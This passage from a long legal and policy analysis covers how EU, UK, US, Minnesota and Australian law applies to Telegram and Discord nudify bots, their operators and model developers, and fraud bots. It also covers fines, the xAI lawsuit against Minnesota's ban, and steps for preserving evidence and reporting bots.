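Neither Telegram nor Discord is on the European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026. The list includes WhatsApp, with 51.7 million users, and Reddit, which the Commission added in August, with 57.2 million.

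AI Forensics wants the Commission to add Telegram. After publishing its study of Italian and Spanish groups in April 2026, it made its case in an open letter, *Networks of abuse, no accountability*. Dozens of organisations signed the letter, including ISD. The signatories argue that large communities shouldn't escape supervision because Telegram calls them private groups, and that the Commission can act without a new law. They also want the EU to make Telegram ban nudify bots. They would exempt truly private messages.

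The letter makes a good case that the abuse is serious, but the threshold for designation depends on the number of users, not their behavior. The letter also overstates the study's count, citing more than 25,000 "active daily users" when the study found 24,671 accounts that had posted at least once in about seven weeks. To decide on designation, the Commission needs a reliable count of the people in the EU who use Telegram's public features. Telegram has that data, and the Commission can request it.

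The signatories also question whether 45 million users is still a sensible threshold. This argument is stronger, since a platform with 40 million users can do a lot of harm, but changing the number would require new legislation.

According to the letter, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, responded to the study by accusing the EU of using campaign groups and the media to justify surveillance and censorship.

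Designation would require Telegram to consider whether features such as its search and Stars make fake nudes easier to find and buy, and then to reduce that risk. An individual notice cannot create this duty. Telegram could still argue that a conversation with a bot is private messaging, like the WhatsApp chats that the Commission left out. The opposing argument is that anyone can open the bot, so its menu is as public as a channel.

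### The UK: duties before and after a report

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services on which users can encounter each other's content to have proportionate systems for dealing with illegal material, and relies less on individual notices. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. Its *Investigation into the provider of Telegram and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists three main duties, in force since 17 March 2025. A platform must try to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, quickly remove such content once it knows about it, and reduce the risk that criminals will use the service for the most serious offences.

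Sharing an intimate image without consent is one of these "priority" offences. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that creating a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or asking someone to create one, will also become a priority offence. The duties would then apply more directly to the bot, because every customer who orders such an image commits an offence through Telegram. Telegram would have to manage that risk even if nobody had reported a picture.

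Since 29 June 2026, a separate rule has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report from the person it shows or their representative. Platforms must also remove any other copies they identify as the same or substantially the same, which helps because a bot can make ten slightly different versions. A platform can refuse if it concludes that the image isn't an illegal intimate image, or that the report didn't come from the person shown or their representative.

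Ofcom also expects platforms to look for known images. Ofcom (2026) gave them until 30 September to start using "hash matching" or show that they had something equally effective. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a picture. If the woman submits hashes of her pictures to a shared database, platforms can block matching uploads without receiving the pictures themselves.

Hash matching can stop a fake from spreading, but it cannot stop a bot from making it, because a new picture has no hash in the database. It also has little effect in private chats, since Ofcom's codes cannot recommend that platforms scan private messages in this way.

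In September Ofcom opened a programme to check compliance, concentrating on adult sites and instant messaging. By 26 October it had approached 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two adult services (Ofcom, *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). It did not name the two or say whether Telegram was one of the 25.

### The UK's offence of supplying a nudify tool

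Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence covers services as well as programs, so it can apply to a bot whose code never leaves the operator's server.

The operator is the obvious defendant, but the Act also has rules for companies in Telegram's position. An internet service that merely transmits users' information doesn't commit the offence if it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents. A service that stores a user's information doesn't commit the offence if it did not know that the information was or contained a generator, and promptly removed the information or blocked access once it knew.

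After a clear report about the bot, Telegram could no longer say that it didn't know, but prosecutors would still have to show that it "supplied" the generator. Telegram could argue that it stores only a profile and some messages while the generator runs elsewhere. The prosecution might answer that Telegram lists the bot in its search results, delivers the bot's pictures and handles the Stars that users pay for them. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

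Location is another obstacle. The offence expressly covers British nationals and organisations acting abroad, but Telegram is a foreign company. Prosecutors would probably have to argue that it committed the offence in the UK by making the bot available there.

The minister Sarah Jones told MPs in April that the government's measures together would "deliver an effective ban on nudification tools" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The measures do ban supplying such a tool, but for Telegram they work mostly like notice and takedown, because the platform's legal risk begins when it learns of a particular bot.

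### Ofcom's investigation and the chatbot gap

Ofcom opened an investigation on 21 April 2026 into whether Telegram has failed in its duties over child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, 2026). It did so after receiving evidence from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and making its own assessment.

The investigation does not cover fake nudes of adults, so a decision against Telegram would not settle its legal duties to the woman in the example. The decision could still be relevant to nudify bots, because AI-made sexual images of children are illegal too and many of the bots' victims are schoolgirls.

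Before Ofcom can make a final decision that Telegram is in breach, it must send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply. The case was still open in June, and Ofcom doesn't appear to have announced a provisional decision since. Ofcom has reportedly also asked Telegram how it detects attempts to recruit people for crimes. The News International's *Telegram faces intense Ofcom scrutiny after alleged arsonist linked to Starmer properties used app* (2026) links those questions to arson attacks on a car and property connected to the prime minister.

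Such cases can end without a fine. When Ofcom took action against file-sharing services, three introduced hash matching and several others made themselves unavailable in the UK.

In February 2026, Ofcom explained why it could not investigate illegal images made by xAI's separate Grok service. It said a chatbot is entirely outside the Online Safety Act if it meets three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it cannot generate pornography (Ofcom, 2026). This statement might seem to exempt nudify bots altogether.

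A nudify bot fails the third condition. But if it ran on its own website and made pictures for one user at a time, it would face only the rules on pornography, which require age checks. Those checks might stop a schoolboy from making fake nude pictures of his teacher, but they would not stop an adult from doing so.

The same bot is in a different position on Telegram, which is plainly a service where users encounter each other's content. Under the Online Safety Act, a bot that the platform does not control can count as a user. If it does, the pictures it sends are user-generated content, and Telegram's duties apply to them. Ofcom does not seem to have tested this reading on a nudify bot.

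The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to do this. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the plans include services that generate images and other media. New rules would mainly affect services outside the big platforms, including websites that a bot's operator might move to.

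### The US: strong immunity and a 48-hour rule

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over material that someone else created. If the woman sued Telegram for delivering the fake, Telegram would reply that the operator made it. Section 230 generally protects a company even after someone has told it about the material, whereas in the EU a good notice can end a host's immunity.

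The protection doesn't prevent federal criminal prosecutions, and courts have denied it to companies that helped create whatever made the material unlawful. It may also not cover payments. In 2025 a federal trial judge in California allowed customers of casino-style apps to pursue claims against Apple, Google and Meta over payments the companies had processed, because he did not consider processing payments to be publishing. A lawyer could make the same argument about Stars, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court may disagree with it.

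The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms that mainly carry user-generated content to offer a way to report intimate images shared without consent, and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers deepfakes and copies, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprinted notice from the Federal Trade Commission. The Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove *identical* copies they know of, so the woman may have to report each variation separately.

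A request under the Act needs much the same information as a notice under the DSA. Playboy's reporting page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, asks for a signature, enough detail to find the picture, a short statement that the person did not consent, and contact information.

Telegram's public channels fit the Act's description of a platform fairly well. It is less clear how the duty applies to private messages, because Congress excluded email but not messaging apps. As in Europe, the woman can't report a picture to Telegram if she doesn't know it exists.

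The FTC enforces the removal duty, and the woman cannot sue Telegram under it. If 48 hours pass without removal, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells her to report the platform on the agency's website. In May 2026 the FTC sent letters warning a dozen websites to comply. There seems to be no public case against Telegram under the Act.

The removal duty does not apply to the bot, so Telegram could delete each picture within 48 hours of the woman reporting it and still leave the bot running.

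Minnesota has tried to ban nudify technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad. Even if the law survives, Telegram could invoke Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws.

### The French case against Pavel Durov

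French prosecutors have pursued Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, personally, whereas regulators usually fine the company. Police arrested him in August 2024, and investigating judges then placed him under formal investigation on charges including complicity in distributing sexual images of children and refusing to give the authorities information they had requested.

Another charge is complicity in running an online platform to enable illegal transactions by an organised group, which carries up to ten years in prison. This charge could be the most relevant to bots, because it covers what people can buy through Telegram as well as what they post, but the published accusations do not mention nudify bots. A court would have to decide how much Durov knew and what he intended, and a conviction over drug sales or child abuse images would not automatically apply to a bot that sells fake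 nudes of adults.

The case has not reached trial. French investigators questioned Durov for a fourth time in July 2026, for more than six hours, according to the AFP news agency, cited by Петров (2026) in *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции* on the Russian state news site Vesti. As he left, his lawyers said that investigators still had no evidence for the accusations. The lawyers also planned to challenge the proceedings in France and at European level, according to *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета. The newspaper suggests that the main accusation was perhaps Durov's refusal to cooperate with the authorities.

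If that is right, the case may affect how Telegram responds to police requests more than which bots it allows. Police who want to find an operator need Telegram's records, such as the network address of the bot's server.

### The platforms' own rules

Both companies can enforce their own rules without waiting for a court. Telegram's terms of service forbid illegal pornography on publicly viewable channels and bots, as well as activities that most countries treat as crimes. The words "publicly viewable" may not cover a bot that shows the public an innocent menu and sends the nudes privately. Either way, Telegram's terms for bot developers let it remove a bot that breaks the law.

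Discord's community guidelines prohibit sexual images, including AI-made ones, of people who have not consented. Bot developers must follow these guidelines too.

Discord also checks some developers in advance. A bot normally cannot join more than 100 servers until Discord has verified it, which includes confirming the developer's identity. Telegram registers bots without any such check. Discord's rule would make it harder to run a nudify bot with a mass audience, and police could ask Discord for the developer's name. It would do little about a bot on a few dozen servers, any of which could belong to a group of school friends.

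| | Telegram | Discord |
|---|---|---|
| Rule closest to nudify bots | No illegal pornography on publicly viewable channels and bots | No sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones |
| Identity check on developers | None at registration | Before a bot can join more than 100 servers |
| What the company counts when it reports enforcement | Groups and channels blocked | Accounts disabled and servers removed, by type of violation |
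| Published count of nudify bots removed | None found | None found |

Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, or about 119,000 a day, according to *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026). That total does not include bots. It also does not show how many of the groups and channels had anything to do with sexual fakes, how long each stayed up, or how many reappeared under new names.

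Discord's transparency reports are more useful in one respect, because they separate types of violation. But the two companies' figures cannot be used to compare how quickly Discord and Telegram remove nudify bots. To make that comparison possible, both would have to publish how many reports they received about such bots, how many bots they removed and how long each removal took.

Digitalt Ansvar's test gives a rough idea of how often Telegram removes reported bots. Only six of the 36 bots that Digitalt Ansvar reported disappeared, and operators may have withdrawn some of those six themselves.

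### What a breach could cost

The maximum fines in the EU and the UK depend on the company's revenue. The example below assumes that Telegram's worldwide revenue is $1 billion a year and that all of it counts when calculating the fine.

| Breach | How the law sets the maximum | Maximum in this example |
|---|---|---|
| DSA duties | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $60 million |
| Giving false information in a DSA investigation | 1% of worldwide annual turnover | $10 million |
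| Continuing to disobey a DSA order | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | About $137,000 a day |
| UK Online Safety Act duties | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | $100 million |
| US Take It Down Act removal duty | An amount per violation, which was $53,088 in 2025 | $53 million for 1,000 violations |

The UK maximum could be lower than $100 million because "qualifying" revenue includes only money from the parts of the service that the Act regulates. The £18 million figure applies to companies with less than £180 million in qualifying revenue.

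American penalties don't depend on revenue. A single ignored request could cost Telegram at most about $53,000. If each ignored request counted as one violation, Telegram would have to ignore 1,131 of them before the possible penalty exceeded the EU maximum of $60 million.

For now, only Belgium can fine Telegram for breaking the DSA's ordinary rules. If Telegram were designated a very large online platform, the Commission could impose the fine, but the EU maximum would still be 6%. By November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA, all of which run designated platforms: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

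These are maximums, and European and British regulators must keep a fine in proportion to the breach. Telegram would be unlikely to face a fine anywhere near the maximum for leaving one bot online after one report. A regulator would have a much stronger case if it could show that Telegram had received hundreds of clear reports about such bots and routinely left them running.

In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a platform, or to make internet providers block it in the UK. These orders could hurt Telegram more than a fine. Blocking Telegram would cut off all its British users, nearly all of whom have never opened a nudify bot, so a court would need strong reasons to agree.

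## What the law requires of the bot's operator and the model's developer

The EU, the UK and the US state of Minnesota now all ban offering a nudify tool, so the operator of a nudify bot faces legal risk even before anyone reports it. Telegram's risk mostly begins when somebody reports the bot. It is less certain how these laws apply to the model's developer. They may not affect a company that released an image generator two years ago, or they may require it to show that it built in adequate safeguards, depending on phrases that no court seems to have interpreted yet.

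### The EU's two tests for providers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers supplying or using a system that makes child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Supplying or using a bot that turns photos of schoolgirls into fake nude images would break both bans.

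The EU Artificial Intelligence Act treats providers and deployers differently. According to the definitions that accompany *Article 5*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. The second is to supply a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the banned output and correct any misuse that the provider sees or hears about. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, confirms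 that the ban on child abuse material covers providers in two situations.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency may use an unfiltered image generator to make pictures of shoes, even if the generator's provider broke the law by supplying it.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the provider states in its instructions and sales materials. Screenshots of a menu that offers to undress people are therefore direct evidence of that purpose, and an investigator can take them without uploading a photo. Recital 12 of the regulation (recitals are explanatory passages that come before a law's binding articles) calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. An operator might respond that it asks users to tick a box confirming consent, but the tick doesn't show that the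 person in the photo agreed, and neither CIR nor ISD found a bot that seemed to check any further.

Recital 12 also gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

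xAI's Grok shows how a general-purpose product could fail the safeguards test. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after xAI launched an image-editing feature. After numbers like that, a provider could hardly call the output unforeseeable. But "sexualised" is a broader category than the EU's ban, which requires exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini falls outside the ban, and so does a cartoon.

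The ban probably covers face-swap bots, though this is less clear. A bot that puts a woman's face on an existing pornographic video is probably best understood as *generating* a new video of a different identifiable person, which the ban covers separately from manipulation. An operator might claim that the ban doesn't apply, because under the regulation a system does not "manipulate" material if it leaves the nudity and the sexual activity as they were, and a face swap changes neither. The examples in recital 12, such as a new background or better contrast, support the reading that the ban applies.

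### Who the ban covers

The law clearly covers the operator of an openly advertised nudify bot. The operator supplies the bot under its own name, so it is a provider even if it has never trained a model, and the bot's menu shows its purpose. It is probably a deployer too, because it runs the system to fill customers' orders. Living outside the EU is no defence if the operator offers the bot to people in the EU. An operator who calls the bot a photo editor may escape the purpose test, but would still fail the safeguards test if the bot undressed people in photos on request.

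An upstream provider is in much the same position. If its API has an "undress" setting, the purpose is plain, and selling only to other businesses doesn't change that. If it sells general image editing with no filters, the safeguards test applies. When the provider's component takes in a photo and returns a fake nude, the operator adds little more than a menu, so the provider has a weak argument that it supplies only a component and that each operator builds the finished system.

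A company such as Google or OpenAI has a better defence when an operator jailbreaks its closed model. The company still controls the model, and under recital 12, companies in that position should watch for misuse where privacy law allows. It has probably complied if it had good safeguards and fixed the gap once it knew, but probably not if it left a well-known jailbreak open for months.

The ban does not apply to private users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore does not break the Act, though someone who makes fakes for sale might. Cases like the teenager's fall to national criminal law, which varies considerably. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared several countries' laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In England and Wales, creating or soliciting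 an intimate image without consent is an offence that only the lower courts can try. South Korea punishes creating such images with up to seven years in prison, and buying, keeping or watching them with up to three.

EU countries have until June 2027 to implement a directive on violence against women that requires them to punish people who create sexual deepfakes and make them public. Even then, someone who creates one and keeps it private may not be breaking that law or the AI Act.

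### Whether a model file is an "AI system"

The ban is harder to apply to people who train and publish models, because it covers AI *systems*, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. According to one of the Act's original recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act's definition of "placing on the market" also lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, while the new bans mention only systems. On this reading, a developer who publishes only a model's weights has not supplied anything that the ban covers.

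Under Recital 12, however, authorities should consider how a provider released its system, for example as open source, when judging what corrections to expect. Lawmakers must therefore have thought that the ban would apply to some open releases.

The two readings are compatible if the ban applies to whatever people can use. Developers often publish weights with a program that runs them or a web page where visitors can try the model, and that package looks like a system. The image tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face were packages of this kind. Weights published without software do not look like a system, even if a competent operator could have them running within an hour.

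The AI Act exempts systems under free and open-source licences from many of its rules, but not from its bans on certain practices. The lack of an interface may not help a company that later adds one, because the finished product would then have to pass both tests.

If an open-weight release does count as a system, the next difficulty is the phrase "significant technical modification". Suppose a developer filters nudity out of its training data, and somebody else trains the model for weeks to produce it. The developer has a good case that the sexual output came from the modification. But an operator can also download a finished add-on file from an archive and load it in a minute. Making that file took significant technical work, but the operator didn't do it, and the regulation does not make clear whose work counts.

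Recital 12 calls only for corrections that are reasonable for the type of release, apparently because a developer has little control after an open release. If so, the developer has to meet most of its duty before release, by filtering the training data and testing whether the model will undress people.

The ban concerns "placing on the market", which means making a system available for the first time. A developer who published a model in 2022 and has not changed it since could argue that they placed it on the market long before December 2026. The Act gives older high-risk systems extra time to comply but expressly excludes the prohibitions from that extension, so a company that still offers an old model on its website would be unwise to rely on the model's age.

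The person who makes a fine-tuned variant may have the least legal exposure, even though the bot may depend on that variant to work. Many variants are only add-on files for a base model, so they look even less like an AI system than ordinary weights do. The Act also counts something as made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Few of the people who uploaded celebrity variants to Civitai did it for tips, so many could call themselves hobbyists. Someone who trains an add-on to undress strangers and sells it by subscription could not make that claim.

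*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) set out AlgorithmWatch's position before the EU settled the final text. The group supported the ban but feared that it would make open-source developers liable for anything others did with their work. It wanted liability to fall only on those who had failed to build adequate safeguards. If a third party removed a model's safeguards, that party should be liable for the new system instead of the original developer. The final text largely follows this approach, though it does not expressly include the rule about third parties. AlgorithmWatch also asked that apps disclose which model they use, but the new bans contain no such duty. Disclosure would have helped investigators, although an anonymous operator would be unlikely to comply.

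Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, worry that the EU's rules cover too little. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in sexual fakes or associated with them. Only eight had a manipulated image still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. The present ban cannot apply directly to a gateway page because the page is not an AI system.

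AlgorithmWatch's rule about third parties is fair to a developer that took precautions, but it helps the woman in the picture only if someone can find the person who removed those precautions. If the uploader and the operator are both anonymous, the developer may be the only party that can be found. This is a practical reason to expect more of developers before release, but it does not show that they broke the law.

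The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle how authorities treat model files, but not how courts do. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on the Act's older prohibitions as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### What a breach of the ban costs

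The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million, or up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a business. Under the AI Act, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized businesses, which would probably include most bot operators. An operator with a turnover of €500,000 a year would face a maximum fine of €35,000, about a month's income. The operator of a popular bot might regard that as a cost of doing business. National authorities can order the operator to withdraw the system, and criminal penalties may also apply.

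The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into a very large online platform. Grok, on X, meets both conditions. A Telegram bot that runs on another company's model meets neither, so national authorities supervise it. If the Commission designated Telegram as a very large online platform, the AI Office might take over, provided that a third party's bot counts as "integrated" into the platform.

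Anyone can complain to the authorities. The Commission says individuals can also enforce the bans directly in court, but they would still need a defendant to sue. On the first day, the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act to ask what they do to keep nudify apps off their services. It did not name Telegram among the recipients.

A developer could face claims for compensation too. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they count medically recognised psychological harm as damage. A victim with a diagnosis like the Korean doctoral student's might argue that an image generator without safeguards was a defective product. She would have to show that the model made the picture, which outsiders can rarely do. The rules also exclude free and open-source software that its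 makers supply outside a commercial activity.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification technology outright, and that Texas and California have passed laws against operators of nudification services. Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

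The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them. To "nudify" a picture means to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to that person. The law also forbids advertising such a service, so a gateway page like those Shultz and colleagues found could be illegal in Minnesota.

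This law is stricter than the EU's in several ways. It has no test of purpose and no defence for a company whose good safeguards failed once. It also has no exception for consent, so a service could break it by making a nude image from a customer's photo of herself. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. In the earlier pricing example, a user got 12 images for $4.90. If that user lived in Minnesota, the operator could owe up to $6 million. The woman in the images can also sue for up to three times her losses, plus punitive damages.

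The main exemption in Minnesota's law covers tools that require the user's technical skill, defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. This protects ordinary photo-editing software. It may not protect an open-weight model that a user has to install, because the definition concerns control over the picture, and typing "remove her clothes" takes no skill even if installing the model does. A developer could instead argue that it no longer owns or controls a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever runs the page where people download the model is more exposed to liability, because the law mentions downloads. However, a host such as Hugging Face could invoke Section 230 immunity, which the law expressly leaves in place, for models that others uploaded.

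xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law restricts far more speech than it needs to and so violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of expression. TechSpot reports xAI's calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 of these images would owe $50 billion. According to Gizmodo, xAI also claims that the law could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of two American politicians as sumo wrestlers.

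Some of these examples are less far-fetched than they sound. Minnesota's law uses the state criminal code's definition of intimate parts, which includes the inner thigh and the breast "of a human being", not only of a woman. A realistic edit that put a man in swimming trunks could therefore fall under the law. The sumo wrestlers are a weaker example, since a reasonable person may not believe that the bodies belong to the politicians.

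The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responded in a court filing that xAI was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win such a case, a challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. The office argued that xAI had effectively conceded that many uses were constitutional and had not come close to showing that the others outweighed them. This is a good answer to a few odd examples, but it would be less convincing if xAI could show that most of the pictures the law covers are harmless.

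On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he ruled xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm during the case, partly because it had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. He did not decide the First Amendment question. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind him had taken a similar view of delay in February. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) describes that case, in which a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking a court to suspend a law on election deepfakes.

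The law is in force but could still be struck down. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law had led to changes in Grok in the state before the September ruling. An operator known only by a Telegram username has much less reason to comply than xAI, which has a known address and a great deal of money to lose.

### The UK and Australia

For a bot's operator, the UK's law is simpler than the EU's. Offering to supply a generator of fake intimate images is an offence, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had bought an image. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives police guidance on the new offences, now in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. No prosecution under them seems to have become public yet.

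The offence also covers adapting a generator, so it can apply to people who fine-tune models. It does not depend on the EU's distinction between a model and a system, so a person who trained a variant specifically to undress real people would have trouble arguing that it was only a file. The developer of a general image model is much safer, because it did not make the model *for use as* a generator of fake intimate images. UK criminal law has no close equivalent of the EU's safeguards test, so a careless developer could fail that test and commit no offence in Britain. The government's consultation on extending the Online Safety Act to AI services could narrow this gap for companies that run a model themselves, but is less likely to affect those that only publish weights.

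Australia's criminal law mostly concerns the pictures. Bailie reports that sending a sexual deepfake carries up to six years in prison under federal law, or seven if the sender also made or altered it. The state of Victoria also punishes making one, with up to three years.

Australia, unusually, also regulates the sites that distribute models. Since December 2024, an industry standard under its Online Safety Act has applied to "model distribution platforms", which let people download AI models capable of making the most harmful material. These sites must forbid users from using models to make that material, and act when users break the rule. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. In November 2025, Hugging Face changed its terms after the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, raised concerns. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that their models will produce child abuse material.

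Placing the duty on the site avoids the question of what counts as an AI system, because the duty applies whatever the file contains. It can also affect thousands of variants at once. But the standard covers child abuse, terrorism and other extreme material, so it does not require a site to act against a model that makes fake nudes only of adult women. A removed variant may also survive in an archive.

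| Party | EU ban | Minnesota's law | UK offence of supplying a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a nudify bot | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Upstream provider | Covered if it offers undressing or has no adequate safeguards | Probably covered | Covered if it supplies the tool for this use |
| Author of a variant made to undress people | Doubtful if it is only a file, or a hobby | Unclear | Probably covered |
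| Developer of a general open-weight image model | Possibly, if the release is a usable system without safeguards | Doubtful once others hold the copies | Unlikely |
| Private user | Not covered | Not covered | Separate offence of creating or requesting an image |

### Fraud bots

None of these bans applies to a bot that writes phishing emails or draws fake passports. The EU's new prohibitions cover only intimate material and child abuse material. They don't cover a face-swapping program that puts a clothed stranger's face on a video call, even if the caller uses it to steal money.

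An older prohibition in the AI Act comes closer. It covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that impairs their ability to make informed decisions and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that ran a romance scam by itself, talking to the victim until she sent money, might meet this description. A bot like WormGPT probably does not, because it writes an email for a criminal who knows what they are getting, and the criminal then uses it to deceive somebody else. A related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty has the same limit.

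The Act's labelling rules could apply to the sellers of face and voice tools. Providers of generative AI must mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover. A scammer has no use for a fake face that other software can detect, so a seller like Haotian AI has good reason to ignore the duty. An authority could prove the breach from the output alone, without showing that anyone had lost money, but it would still have to find the seller.

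Fraud bots fall mainly under ordinary criminal law, which in some places is tougher than the new laws on nudify tools. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make or supply an article, including a program or data, for use in fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, compared with three for supplying a nudify tool. A prosecutor has to show that the seller knew the article was designed for fraud or intended someone to use it that way, and a name like FraudGPT helps to prove this. A separate offence covers tools for breaking into computers, and a 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish the sale of such tools.

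Courts have already applied these laws to services that resemble the bots. In 2025 a court in Manchester sentenced Zak Coyne to eight and a half years in prison for his part in LabHost, a website that sold ready-made phishing pages by subscription. In the United States, OnlyFake's creator pleaded guilty over fake identity documents. Neither case required a law about AI. Fraud law also covers a seller who takes cryptocurrency for a criminal chatbot that doesn't exist, though the buyers are unlikely to report him.

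The seller of a general-purpose "uncensored" chatbot is harder to convict than the operator of a nudify bot. The seller can say that the chatbot is for security research or fiction, and some customers will use it for that. The operator of a nudify bot has less room for this defence, because undressing a stranger in a photo has few innocent uses.

Developers can sue people who misuse their models, even before identifying all the defendants, as Microsoft did over stolen keys. A developer can also close an account under its own terms, as Google could with Xanthorox. A scam victim can sue the person who deceived her if she can find him, but she would have difficulty suing the model's developer, who neither knew about the scam nor intended it.

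The AI Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary EU code of practice lists attacks on computer systems among these risks. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training GPT-J, the small model behind the original WormGPT, took less than a hundredth of that, and an operator doesn't need a bigger model to write phishing emails.

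## Getting a bot removed and checking that it stays removed

Deleting a bot may not keep the service offline, because the operator can register a replacement through BotFather within minutes and send the old customers there. An investigator also has to deal with whatever helps the operator rebuild, such as a backup website, a customer channel or a working payment route.

A sensible order is to save the evidence, find out what else belongs to the operator, report the bot to the platform, and then approach the other companies involved and, if necessary, a court. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself shouldn't wait to complete all these steps. She can save what she needs and report the picture the same day, which starts the 48-hour removal deadline in the UK and the US.

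### Saving the evidence

The investigator should collect evidence before reporting a bot, because when Telegram deletes the bot, its menu, prices and links disappear too. The investigator should take dated screenshots of them, including the full addresses, and keep a log of who took each one. It also helps to record the bot's numeric ID, which stays the same when the username changes, so that the investigator can tell whether a bot with a new name is the old account or a new one.

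If the case might go to court, the investigator can calculate a hash of each screenshot on the day it is taken. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since then.

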